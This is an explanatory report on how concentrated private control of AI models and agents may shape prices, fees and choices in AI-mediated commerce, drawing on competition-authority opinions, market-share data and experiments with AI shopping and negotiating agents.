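# Private control of AI systems and who sets the value of AI-mediated exchange

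## What is AI-mediated exchange, and who could set its value?

AI-mediated exchange is any trade in which an AI system finds, ranks, negotiates or completes the deal. Examples include a chatbot choosing and ordering headphones for someone, and a manufacturer's software negotiating a steel delivery with a supplier's software. A few private companies build the most capable of these systems. People who study markets and government disagree about how much those companies can control prices, what buyers know and who gains from trade, and about who should hold them accountable.

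An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, that trains AI models and offers them to others. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text or actions. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. Some developers publish their parameters, so that anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models, while others keep the parameters private and sell access. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and developers bill businesses for it by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. In November 2026 Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Fable model from $10 to $8 per million tokens read and from $50 to $40 per million written (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

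An AI agent is a system built on such a model that carries out tasks for a user, such as searching, negotiating or buying, with little supervision. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers since the middle of 2026. Economists would call such an agent a proxy consumer, the term *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses. A proxy consumer recommends or buys on a person's behalf, with an imperfect grasp of what that person wants.

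### A sale with $40 to share

"Value" can mean three things here. A good's worth to a buyer is the most the buyer would pay for it. Its price is what the buyer actually pays. The gain from trade is the difference between the good's worth to the buyer and the least the seller would accept. "Who gets the value" is usually a question about how the buyer, the seller and any intermediaries divide that gain.

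Suppose a buyer would pay up to $120 for a pair of headphones, a shop would accept as little as $80, and an AI agent arranges the sale. The gain from trade is $40. If the price is *p* and the shop pays a fee *f* to whoever runs the agent or the checkout, then the buyer keeps 120 − *p*, the shop keeps *p* − *f* − 80, and the fee collector takes *f*. The three amounts always add up to $40.

| Price | Fee | Buyer keeps | Shop keeps | Fee collector takes |
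|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $0 | $30 | $10 | $0 |
| $100 | $0 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| $110 | $0 | $10 | $30 | $0 |
| $100 | $10 | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| $105 | $10 | $15 | $15 | $10 |

In the last two rows the shop pays the same $10 fee, but at a price of $105 it passes half the fee on to the buyer. So the party that pays a fee doesn't always bear all of it. If the fee were above $40, no price would suit both sides and the sale would not happen.

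Without the agent, there might also be no gain to divide, because the buyer might never have found the shop or got round to ordering. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, built a simulated car-rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and the rental firms. Renters with an assistant were $8.70 a day better off, and more than two-fifths of that gain came from getting a car at all. Without an assistant, about one renter in six failed to get a car.

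### Five points of influence

A developer can affect the headphone sale through the price of using the AI, the options the agent shows or picks, the bargaining, the fees and technical rules, and the information the buyer sees.

The price of the AI is the easiest to calculate. If the agent reads 100,000 tokens of product pages and reviews and writes 10,000 tokens, the job costs $1.20 at the new Claude Fable rates, or 3 percent of the $40 gain. At the old rates it would have cost $1.50. Many consumers instead pay a flat subscription or use a free service, and the developer then has to recover the cost somewhere else, perhaps from sellers.

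The agent's choice of which sellers to show can affect what the buyer pays far more than token prices do. Say a second shop stocks the same headphones and would accept $85. If the buyer sees both offers, the first shop can't ask much more than $85 without losing the sale, and the buyer keeps roughly $35. If the agent leaves the second shop out, the first can ask for anything up to $120. The omission could cost the buyer about $35, more than a hundred times the thirty cents saved by the cut in token prices. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report by Sally Hubbard for the Open Markets Institute, asks the question that such omissions raise, which is whether the agent acts for the user or for a corporation.

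The answer also depends on how the rest of the market responds. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a shopping assistant draws up a shortlist. The assistant's effect on consumers depends on which products the platform carries. Consumers as a group always gain at the platform's expense under one assortment, but under another, one possible outcome benefits the platform and leaves consumers worse off overall.

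When agents bargain, the split depends partly on how the model behaves. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes experiments in which language models bargained as buyer and seller with different levels of patience, measured as the fraction of a deal's value that remains after a round of delay. With both sides at 0.9, buyers took 51.5 percent of the gain, which would be $20.60 of the $40. When the seller's patience was lowered to 0.4, the buyers' share rose to 70.9 percent, or about $28, which was still about 20 percentage points below what bargaining theory predicted. When sellers were the more patient side, buyers still got around 40 percent, well above the theoretical prediction. The models drifted toward an even split whichever side had the stronger bargaining position, which helps weak bargainers at the expense of strong ones without either party having chosen it.

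A leak of the buyer's $120 limit would matter more than any of this, because the shop could then ask for $119. Colville warns that concentrated control could lead to this kind of "surveillance pricing," with agents as the source of the personal data, but does not present it as something already observed.

Fees come directly out of the gain, as the table shows. Technical rules work less visibly, by determining who needs whose permission. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a bargain between a user, the provider of the user's agent, and a platform where the user has an account. If the platform may refuse automated access, the user and the agent can't produce anything there without its consent, and the platform can charge for that consent. A protected right to delegate takes away the platform's power to refuse and so changes how the three divide the gain, even if the software stays the same. The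 platform need not be an AI developer, but AI developers do write some of the rules. Anthropic created the protocol that many agents use to reach outside tools and data, while the cryptocurrency company Coinbase created one for payments. None of the protocols compared in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) yet settles who gets a good when many agents want the same one.

Information affects worth, the first of the three senses of value. Suppose the agent repeats a false claim about battery life to a buyer who would pay no more than $90 if they knew the truth. At a price of $100, the buyer expects to gain $20 but loses $10. Better information can prevent such losses. Huang and Xiao cite a randomised trial in a real marketplace, where a shopping tool that displayed the full price removed most of the overcharge that sellers had obtained by adding fees late in the purchase.

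Hadfield and Koh distinguish the harm an agent's mistake does to its own user from the effect of many such mistakes on everyone. A single sale of headphones won't move a market price, and even with many mistakes, prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the errors are independent and average out to zero. But if the agents share a bias, such as favoring one marketplace, prices may stop combining scattered information about what people want, a function the economist Friedrich Hayek attributed to them. Agents that run on the same few models seem unlikely to err independently, which is the best reason to worry more about a developer's default settings than about any one shop's. A shared bias need not be harmful, however, and Hadfield and Koh also cite a model in which such distortions lower prices enough to leave consumers better off.

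### Market power, gatekeepers and accountability

Market power is the ability to hold prices or terms away from the competitive level without losing most customers. The OECD's *The evolving concept of market power in the digital economy* (2022), a background note for competition officials, defines it as keeping prices above that level or quality below it. Including quality matters for AI because a developer could charge nothing and still provide a worse ranking than competition would allow. Market power moves money from buyers to sellers, but Haltom (2015), in *Market Power*, points out that economists worry more about the trades it prevents. With a $15 fee, the headphone sale would still happen because $25 of gain would remain. A sale with only $12 of gain to share would not happen, and nobody would collect the fee.

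The OECD warns that a large market share is weak evidence of market power in digital markets, because a leading firm may face rivals who could displace it quickly. A market is called contestable if rivals can enter and users can switch. The OECD takes the argument from contestability seriously, but notes that newcomers' past success in entering a market does not prove that they could do so again.

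A gatekeeper is a firm that others must go through to reach their customers. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) legally defines it as a company that has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, provides an important gateway between businesses and end users, and holds an entrenched and durable position or is likely to hold one soon. This test doesn't mention market power, which a gatekeeper may lack. The OECD note describes markets with several competing platforms, each of which is the only route to its own group of users. A shop that needs all of those users has to deal with every platform, however hard the platforms compete to sign people up. Personal agents could become gatekeepers in this way if most people settle on one and let it do their shopping. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research centre sceptical of such regulation, argues that the leaders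 in AI "can hardly be characterized as 'gatekeepers'", because new firms are entering at every level of the industry and startups took an early lead over established firms. Both positions depend on how readily people change agents.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than good behaviour or openness. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) turns the definition into a grading scale for AI governance, on which an arrangement fails if it lacks information, judgement or sanction, and counts as strained if the information depends on the company's own reports. For the headphone buyer, a published ranking policy would supply some of the information. Accountability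 would also require a body able to establish that the agent left out the $85 shop, and a penalty if the omission was improper.

### What "unelected" adds

In November 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the CBS journalist Anderson Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has also called for democratic processes to settle key questions about AI, as Daly notes in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (2026).

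The complaint that AI developers are unelected also applies to many people whose power is widely accepted. Nobody elects the head of a supermarket chain, but most people think it is enough that customers can shop elsewhere, shareholders can replace the management and courts can enforce the law. People also generally accept the authority of unelected judges. Being unelected is therefore an objection to AI developers in particular only if something about their power makes the usual checks on a company inadequate.

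One candidate is the reach of their decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that systems which rank speech, filter applicants and steer attention already govern people. It borrows the philosopher Seth Lazar's idea that these systems largely determine people's access to knowledge and goods, and the choices open to them. On this view, a system can work well and still lack the right to rule, because good performance isn't authorization. Nor does a developer gain authorization by publishing a document that sets out how its models should behave. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) grants that the people who wrote Anthropic's document are serious, but denies that seriousness confers democratic authority. The argument has a difficulty, because Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among those subject to a power that its holder exercises it rightfully.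 By that definition, an unelected developer would seem to be legitimate if its users were content.

The lack of alternatives is easier to test, and some current evidence favours the companies. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November price cut put its new models 20 percent below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also advertised lower costs. Colville, who fears an agent monopoly, accepts that the risks are lower where users can easily change agents. However, competition on token prices affects only one of the five points, and a buyer who never learns about the $85 shop has no reason to switch agents.

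The remaining effects are on people who are not customers and so have nothing to cancel. The argument is strongest on safety. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects to Altman's remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, because the people who would suffer them had no part in the choice. In commerce, the obvious case is a shop that the AI system leaves out, which may have no contract with the developer.

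Shoppers without an agent might also be affected, because sellers who lose fee income from assisted customers might raise prices for everybody. Huang and Xiao tested this in their rental market. They predicted beforehand that unassisted renters would pay an extra $3.60 a day. The average increase across thirty simulated markets was about $0.40, with a margin of error that included zero, and in further runs the result depended mainly on how the sellers set their fees. However, the simulated renters read the small print on more than 80 percent of days, compared with 1 percent or less for real shoppers in field studies.

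## How concentrated is control of AI, and what does it do to the price of AI?

An AI agent that orders headphones depends on several kinds of supplier. Some companies design and make chips, others fill data centres with them and rent out the computing power, and others own the training data. AI developers use these inputs to make models, and agent makers build the models into products for users. Google operates at all of these levels, while most companies operate at only one or two. Both the concentration of control and the quality of the evidence for it vary considerably between levels.

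### From chips to agents

Chips are the most concentrated level. In 2023 Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, according to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a bank's estimate from February 2024 of 98 percent for those used in data centres. Both figures are old for this industry, and they leave out the chips that Google designs for its own AI work, which are a different type, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips was somewhat lower even then.

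The three largest cloud providers held 74 percent of the world market in 2023, according to the OECD brief. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), the text of a speech to a meeting at the European Parliament, puts three companies' share of capacity at roughly two-thirds. The two figures may measure different things, so the lower one doesn't show that the leaders lost market share. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

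Researchers can't report market shares for data because most of it is never sold, but they can observe who blocks whom from using it. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 finding that 79 percent of US news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawler, while Google, Meta and xAI could train on material from platforms that they or their owners control.

Control of models looks far less concentrated if one counts companies. The OECD found 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453 over the same period. But Brookings cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, account for about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. If usage is measured in tokens, customers pay about six times as much per token for closed models as for open ones (96 ÷ 80 compared with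 4 ÷ 20).

At the end of the chain, where companies reach users, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the world's AI agent sector in May 2026, according to *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), an opinion by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence.

### What the 84 percent counts

The authority took this number from a French news site, which got it from the research firm Sensor Tower. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) breaks it down into 46.4 percent for OpenAI's ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Google's Gemini and 10.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude. These are shares of unique users across mobile apps and the web, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026).

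The 84 percent is a share of people, so someone who asks ChatGPT one question a month counts as much as someone who uses it all day, and a free user counts as much as a subscriber. Such data mostly leaves out businesses that build a model into their own software. The category also covers AI assistants in general, and many of their users have never had one carry out a task for them, let alone buy anything.

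ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90 percent of time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sensor Tower. By this measure, DeepSeek, which the French authority doesn't count among the leaders, replaces Claude in the top three. Both measures show a concentrated market, but a regulator deciding which companies to watch would get a different list from each.

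However, ChatGPT's leading share has fallen from 65.3 percent in December 2024 to 52.8 percent a year later and 46.4 percent in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower data cited on the website of the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often summarise market shares in one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred companies with 1 percent each scores 100. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a market split 80–20 scores 6,800 and one split 50–50 scores 5,000.

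The table shows the formula applied to the user shares for May 2026. The result is illustrative only, because an authority would first have to define the market and would normally prefer shares of sales.

| Company | Share of users | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46.4% | 2,153 |
| Google | 27.7% | 767 |
| Anthropic | 10.3% | 106 |
| All others | 15.6% | 0 to 134 |
| Total | 100% | 3,026 to about 3,160 |

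The low end assumes that the other companies are all tiny. The high end assumes that one is as big as Anthropic and a second has the remaining share. Either way, the index is about what three equal companies would produce (3,333), well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. ChatGPT's share alone contributed 4,264 in December 2024, so concentration by this measure has fallen by at least 1,100 points.

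The effect of concentration on prices depends on how companies compete. In one textbook model, companies choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. The average profit margin then equals the concentration index (written as a fraction) divided by the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. With an index of 0.31 and an elasticity of 2, the margin would be about 15 percent. In another model, companies with identical products undercut each other, so two companies are enough to push the price down to cost. Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that the market for AI models was close to this second case, because observers reported that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

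### Falling prices and more rivals

Falling prices are the best evidence of rivalry. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of what developers charge per token for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving every year. Prices fell in every segment the OECD examined, including coding and agents.

The OECD also tracks what it calls the AI economic frontier, the best performance available at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight. Few stay there for more than a few months before someone offers a better or cheaper model, a pattern that would be unusual in a settled monopoly.

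Still, the eight do not all compete for the same customers. A cheap, less capable model is on the frontier if no better model costs as little, so a company that needs the most capable model available may have only two or three to choose from. The OECD itself calls the market highly oligopolistic.

Because the index adjusts for quality, it falls when a new model matches last year's best at a fifth of the price, even if the newest top model costs as much as the old one did. Top models have become more expensive. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens read when it came out in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable costs $8 even after the November 2026 cut. Fable can do much that GPT-5 couldn't, so this isn't an ordinary price rise, but a customer who always wants the best model would not see the OECD's 80 percent fall in their bills.

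A falling price doesn't rule out market power, because costs have been falling too. If a developer's costs dropped by 90 percent while its price dropped by 80 percent, the ratio of price to cost would have doubled. Margins would settle the question, but developers don't publish their cost per token. Leading developers have reported losses, so they probably haven't earned monopoly profits so far.

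### The case that the market will tip

Korinek and Vipra worried that the AI market would "tip", meaning that one or a few companies would end up with nearly all of it, even though they recognized how competitive it was. By November 2024, sixteen developers had overtaken the original version of GPT-4, which had led the field alone a year earlier. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

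Their precedent is the online platforms of the early 2000s. Those markets also began with a first mover and a rush of entrants, who were attracted by the hope of being among the survivors. They competed fiercely for years and lost a great deal of money. When the losses became unsustainable, most of them gave up, and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. On this account, heavy losses and low prices are to be expected before a market tips.

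Korinek and Vipra list four forces that concentrated platform markets in a few companies: economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from user data, and inertia. They think network effects are much weaker in AI, because ChatGPT is no more useful to one person when another joins. User data helps, but they don't consider it the main source of better models. They are more worried about economies of scale. Spending on computing for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, and the more it costs to stay at the frontier, the fewer companies a market of a given size can support.

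Suppose that developers together earn $60 billion a year above their running costs, and that staying at the frontier costs each of them $10 billion. The market can then support six developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples while earnings only double, it can support four. Korinek and Vipra accept that earnings might grow faster than costs, and they don't claim to know which will grow faster.

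In the two years since, ChatGPT has lost share and the number of developers has grown, which appears to contradict them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the platforms also competed for years before weaker firms dropped out, and their markets would have seemed just as reassuring partway through that period.

User inertia is easier to check. Fortune (2026) cites data from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that only one in five AI users uses more than one app. But people do switch when they have a reason. *State of AI 2026*, a Sensor Tower post (Huang, 2026), reports that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate in the week of 9 March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined one. Many of them seem to have gone to Claude, whose US share rose from 4.4 to nearly 14 percent in a year.

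These users were reacting to something on the news. They would get no such signal if an agent ranked options badly or left out a shop, so the episode is better evidence about brand loyalty than about whether users would leave an agent over its recommendations. Switching may also get harder as an agent builds up a long history of its user's habits and preferences, the Autorité de la concurrence warns.

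### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply at a lower total cost than two could. Some legal scholars argue that AI fits this definition because training a model is expensive, while using it to answer one more question is cheap. They want governments to consider regulating AI companies much like utilities.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay by Goldstein and Salib (2026) in the *Minnesota Law Review*, begins by arguing that AI's fixed cost is too small relative to demand to keep rivals out. Training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion, and serving ChatGPT's users perhaps $5 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025.

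Goldstein and Salib's figures don't quite support their title. With a fixed cost of $1 billion and running costs of $5 billion, one company could serve everybody for $6 billion, while two companies that each trained a model and shared the users would spend $7 billion in total. On these numbers the market meets the formal definition of a natural monopoly, unless running costs per user rise as a company grows. The figures do support the more important practical claim that a smaller rival could compete. A rival with a quarter of the market would take in $3.25 billion, spend $1.25 billion on running its model and $1 billion on training it, and have $1 billion left over. That surplus would have to cover research, staff and failed experiments, though, and Goldstein and Salib concede that frontier companies were operating at a significant loss, which they attribute to investment in research and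 growth.

Goldstein and Salib's second argument is that the world's best model is very expensive to train, but followers can train an equally good one cheaply six months later. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a better model that it had trained for just over $5 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure left out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without redoing the research.

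Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so most of the money goes to the last small improvement, and a follower that can do without it saves most of the cost. A leading developer can therefore charge monopoly prices only for abilities that its newest model has and free models lack, and only for a short time.

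The share of revenue going to closed models is hard to reconcile with the argument that followers turn each advance into a cheap commodity within months. Customers still pay several times as much per token for closed models. Brookings attributes this to lock-in, because moving an application from one company's interface to another's is costly and risky. Customers may also value the six-month lead or the better service. Under either explanation, the leading companies have some power over price.

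Goldstein and Salib's last argument is that a little market power may be good, because the prospect of temporary profit gives companies a reason to invest in innovation. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work implies that innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to push them to improve, but not so much that they can't profit from success. They conclude that utility-style regulation would be a mistake and that the best policy for now may be to do nothing, though much of their argument depends on the profit being temporary.

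The essay also covers only models, deliberately leaving out chips, cloud computing and companies that operate at several levels. At the level of agents, the Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, an English summary of the French opinion, distinguishes entering the market, which is fairly easy because a newcomer can use somebody else's model, from expanding, which is hard. Google can put Gemini into Android, Microsoft can put Copilot into Office and Meta can put its assistant into WhatsApp, while a newcomer has to win users one at a time. A market can become concentrated in this way even if AI models are nothing like a natural monopoly.

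### Are the leaders pulling away?

Korinek and Vipra describe a further force that the old platforms didn't have, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so a developer with a better in-house model than its rivals can build the next one faster, then use that one to build its successor. The leader's advantage would grow with each round, as long as further progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly.

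In 2024 this was mostly a conjecture. Korinek and Vipra thought the rapid pace of AI progress already reflected the loop, and they pointed to Google's announcement that AI was producing more than a quarter of the company's new code.

A share of code doesn't measure how fast research moves, and even a clear speed-up at one company wouldn't show that the gap between companies is growing. Showing that would require comparing the pace at several developers, because if all of them speed up equally, their order stays the same. Followers can also use the leaders' published models for their own research, although not the models the leaders keep private.

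Open-weight developers matter most here. Goldstein and Salib put them about six months behind the frontier, and in late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind. If AI sped up research, the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in capability. At twice the speed of progress, a developer six months behind would be missing as much capability as one a year behind at the old pace. For routine work, such as comparing two headphone offers, the gap may not matter at all, because a model from last year can do it. For research or finding security flaws, customers might pay a great deal to be six months ahead.

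### What a bust would do

The investment that keeps so many AI companies competing may not last. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like the one that followed the railroad boom could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, also sees signs of a speculative bubble and urges governments to prepare now to refuse bailouts to the largest companies. Bailing out only the companies too important to fail would add to the concentration, since smaller rivals would go under without help.

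Large technology companies have absorbed some AI developers without any bust. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid the company $650 million in a licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was a major reason for these deals.

In a crash, much would depend on who could still raise money. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have large profits from older businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't. Korinek and Vipra list Microsoft and Nvidia among OpenAI's investors, and Alphabet (Google's parent) and Amazon among Anthropic's. If outside finance became unavailable, the two most successful newcomers might have to raise money from companies they now compete with. Similarly, according to the OECD, integrated companies can survive high energy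 prices and tighter credit more easily than their smaller rivals.

On the other hand, a bust would leave behind many underused chips and data centres, which an entrant could rent cheaply. Open-weight models would also survive, because people who have downloaded a model can keep running it after its developer closes, though someone would still have to pay to train the next one. Wheeler's worry seems sound for the frontier, where a company has to keep spending to keep its place, but weaker for the ordinary uses that existing models already serve well.

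### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

According to the Autorité de la concurrence, developers charge businesses that pay by the token one rate for tokens the model reads, another for tokens it has already processed and can reuse, and a third, the highest, for tokens it writes, because writing takes the most computing. In June 2026, prices ranged from a few cents per million tokens for the cheapest models to tens of dollars for the most capable. Google and OpenAI also charge more for some models once a request passes a certain length.

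An agent uses many more tokens than a chatbot does, largely because it works in steps and rereads its earlier work at each one. Say an agent takes 20 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens of web pages and notes. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 40,000 at the last, for a total of 420,000 tokens, although the material is only 40,000 tokens long. The lower rate for reused tokens reduces the added cost but doesn't eliminate it. The French authority cites research finding that coding agents can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary task.

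The price of a token can fall while the price of getting something done rises. If tokens cost $10 per million, an answer that uses 10,000 tokens costs 10 cents. If the price then falls by 80 percent, to $2 per million, but the user hands the whole job to an agent that needs 200,000 tokens, the job costs 40 cents, four times as much as before. After an 80 percent price cut, the bill rises if token use grows more than fivefold.

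Real figures show the same pattern. The authority cites a study by the accounting firm EY, which put the cost of an AI answer at 4 cents in 2023 and the average cost of a complex task organised by an agent at $1.20 in 2026. These are different products, and the second may be well worth the money, for example if the agent finds a shop that saves its user $35 on headphones. But the comparison shows why the OECD's price index shouldn't be treated as the cost of using AI, which the OECD also warns against.

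A higher price per task therefore doesn't prove that a developer is overcharging, but it does affect who bears the cost. Under a flat subscription, the developer loses money on heavy users, and those losses grew as agents spread. Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, seven times as many as a year before. Since April 2026, Anthropic has charged business subscribers for usage on top of a per-person fee. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT for Americans on its free and cheapest plans, so advertisers also pay.

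Charging by the token also makes it harder to compare what models cost. A customer can easily look up two token prices, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens each model uses, which the customer finds out afterwards. A developer that trains its model to think at greater length raises the customer's bill without changing its token price. Customers who run the same task thousands of times can measure this and switch, but people who send an agent shopping once a month can't.

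Inference costs weigh most on small companies that build agents on other people's models. The Autorité de la concurrence considers these costs a particular obstacle to growth because they rise with every new user. A model developer with its own agent pays only what it costs to run the model, while a rival that rents the same model pays the list price, which includes any margin the developer has added.

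### Access as a second price

All this assumes that the model is for sale. When someone can't buy a good, economists who build price indexes can assign it the lowest price at which that person would choose to buy none. By this method, a model that a developer withholds has a very high price for everyone excluded, and the price drops on the day of release. The OECD's index doesn't capture this because it covers only models that customers can reach through the cloud. Prices for those models could fall by 80 percent while developers continued to withhold their best ones.

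Developers have given favoured customers early access for years. Korinek and Vipra observe that OpenAI put Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley ahead of their competitors by letting them use GPT-4 before others could. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of companies and organisations access to models that Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. The OECD accepts that the reason was cybersecurity but counts the arrangement as a possible source of undue competitive advantage.

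Both descriptions can be true. Such a scheme is meant to give defenders a head start, and it gives a bank or cloud company inside it an advantage over one outside, whatever anybody intended. Knowing how the developer chose the members would help to tell the two apart. Responsibility for widely used software would be a security reason to include a company, but an existing investment in the developer would not. The advantage is brief if access spreads once the flaws are fixed.

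An AI provider can change or end its customers' access to a model. When OpenAI changed the interface to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications that relied on it faced costly migrations, according to Brookings. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this risk, and that protection may be worth more to it than the lower price.

A government can also cut off access to a developer's models. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off everyone who was not American from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the restriction a few weeks later. Until then, a French company that depended on either model would have been unable to buy access at any price.

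## What do AI agents buy for people, and who decides?

Many more people ask AI what to buy than let it buy for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 percent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trust it to handle transactions for them. So for now, AI developers influence shopping mainly through advice that people can ignore. Most experiments on agents' choices, however, test agents that make the purchase themselves.

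### How much agents buy

Agent commerce, meaning online shopping in which an AI agent recommends or buys the product, looks large or tiny depending on the measure. The Autorité de la concurrence puts agents' share of traffic to e-commerce sites at under 5 percent, and thinks it could reach 20 to 25 percent by 2030. On Cyber Monday 2026, 91 percent more shoppers reached US retail sites through a link in an AI service than a year earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). That is slower growth than the year before, when Adobe's two-year figure implies that this traffic rose nearly eightfold. These visits were 72 percent more likely than others to end in a purchase. People who have already compared products with a chatbot are probably closer to a decision when they arrive, so the difference doesn't show that AI persuaded anyone to buy.

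Adobe was counting people who clicked on links. Agents that completed the purchase themselves made less than 1 percent of Black Friday and Cyber Monday transactions, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders over those days, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), which cites the New York Times. That is about 0.05 percent of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period of 2025. Reportedly, few of the shoppers who saw a Walmart product inside ChatGPT went on to buy it. But in November 2026 Walmart let customers use Muse, Meta's personal agent, to look for Black Friday deals, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026).

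Agent orders are growing very fast from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers merchants that use the company's fraud-prevention services, puts them at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

In Forter's data for the week before Cyber Monday, Muse, which Meta had introduced in September, placed 53 percent of agent orders. xAI's Grok placed 19 percent, OpenAI's two agents 20 percent and Google's 2 percent. Anthropic isn't listed. Agents from the three companies with 84 percent of the world's AI assistant users therefore placed only about 22 percent of these orders. This is good evidence that the leading companies can lose their place quickly, at least among Forter's merchants. It is weaker evidence that small companies can compete, because Meta already reached billions of people through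 its other apps.

### A mock shop with eight products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES to find out what agents choose when nobody tells them what to prefer. The shop covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. Each page showed eight products, based on real Amazon listings, in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and a request to pick a good product for a typical person, then put one item in the basket.

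The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers shuffled the products' positions at random. In some experiments they also randomised tags, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews to measure how much each affected the agent's choice.

In 1,000 trials per category that varied only the products' positions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25 percent of the time. Some products, including the Amazon Basics stapler, got no sales. If people delegated their shopping this way, a manufacturer's sales would depend on which company's AI its customers used.

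| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the one item that was 1% cheaper | 0.5% | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| Missed the cheapest item when all prices differed slightly | 8.3% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| Missed the one item rated 0.1 stars higher | 28.7% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Chance of selection with a "sponsored" tag, starting from 10% | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chance of selection with an "overall pick" tag, starting from 10% | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
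| Average gain in share from a rewritten description | 2.7 points | 5.6 points | 4.8 points |

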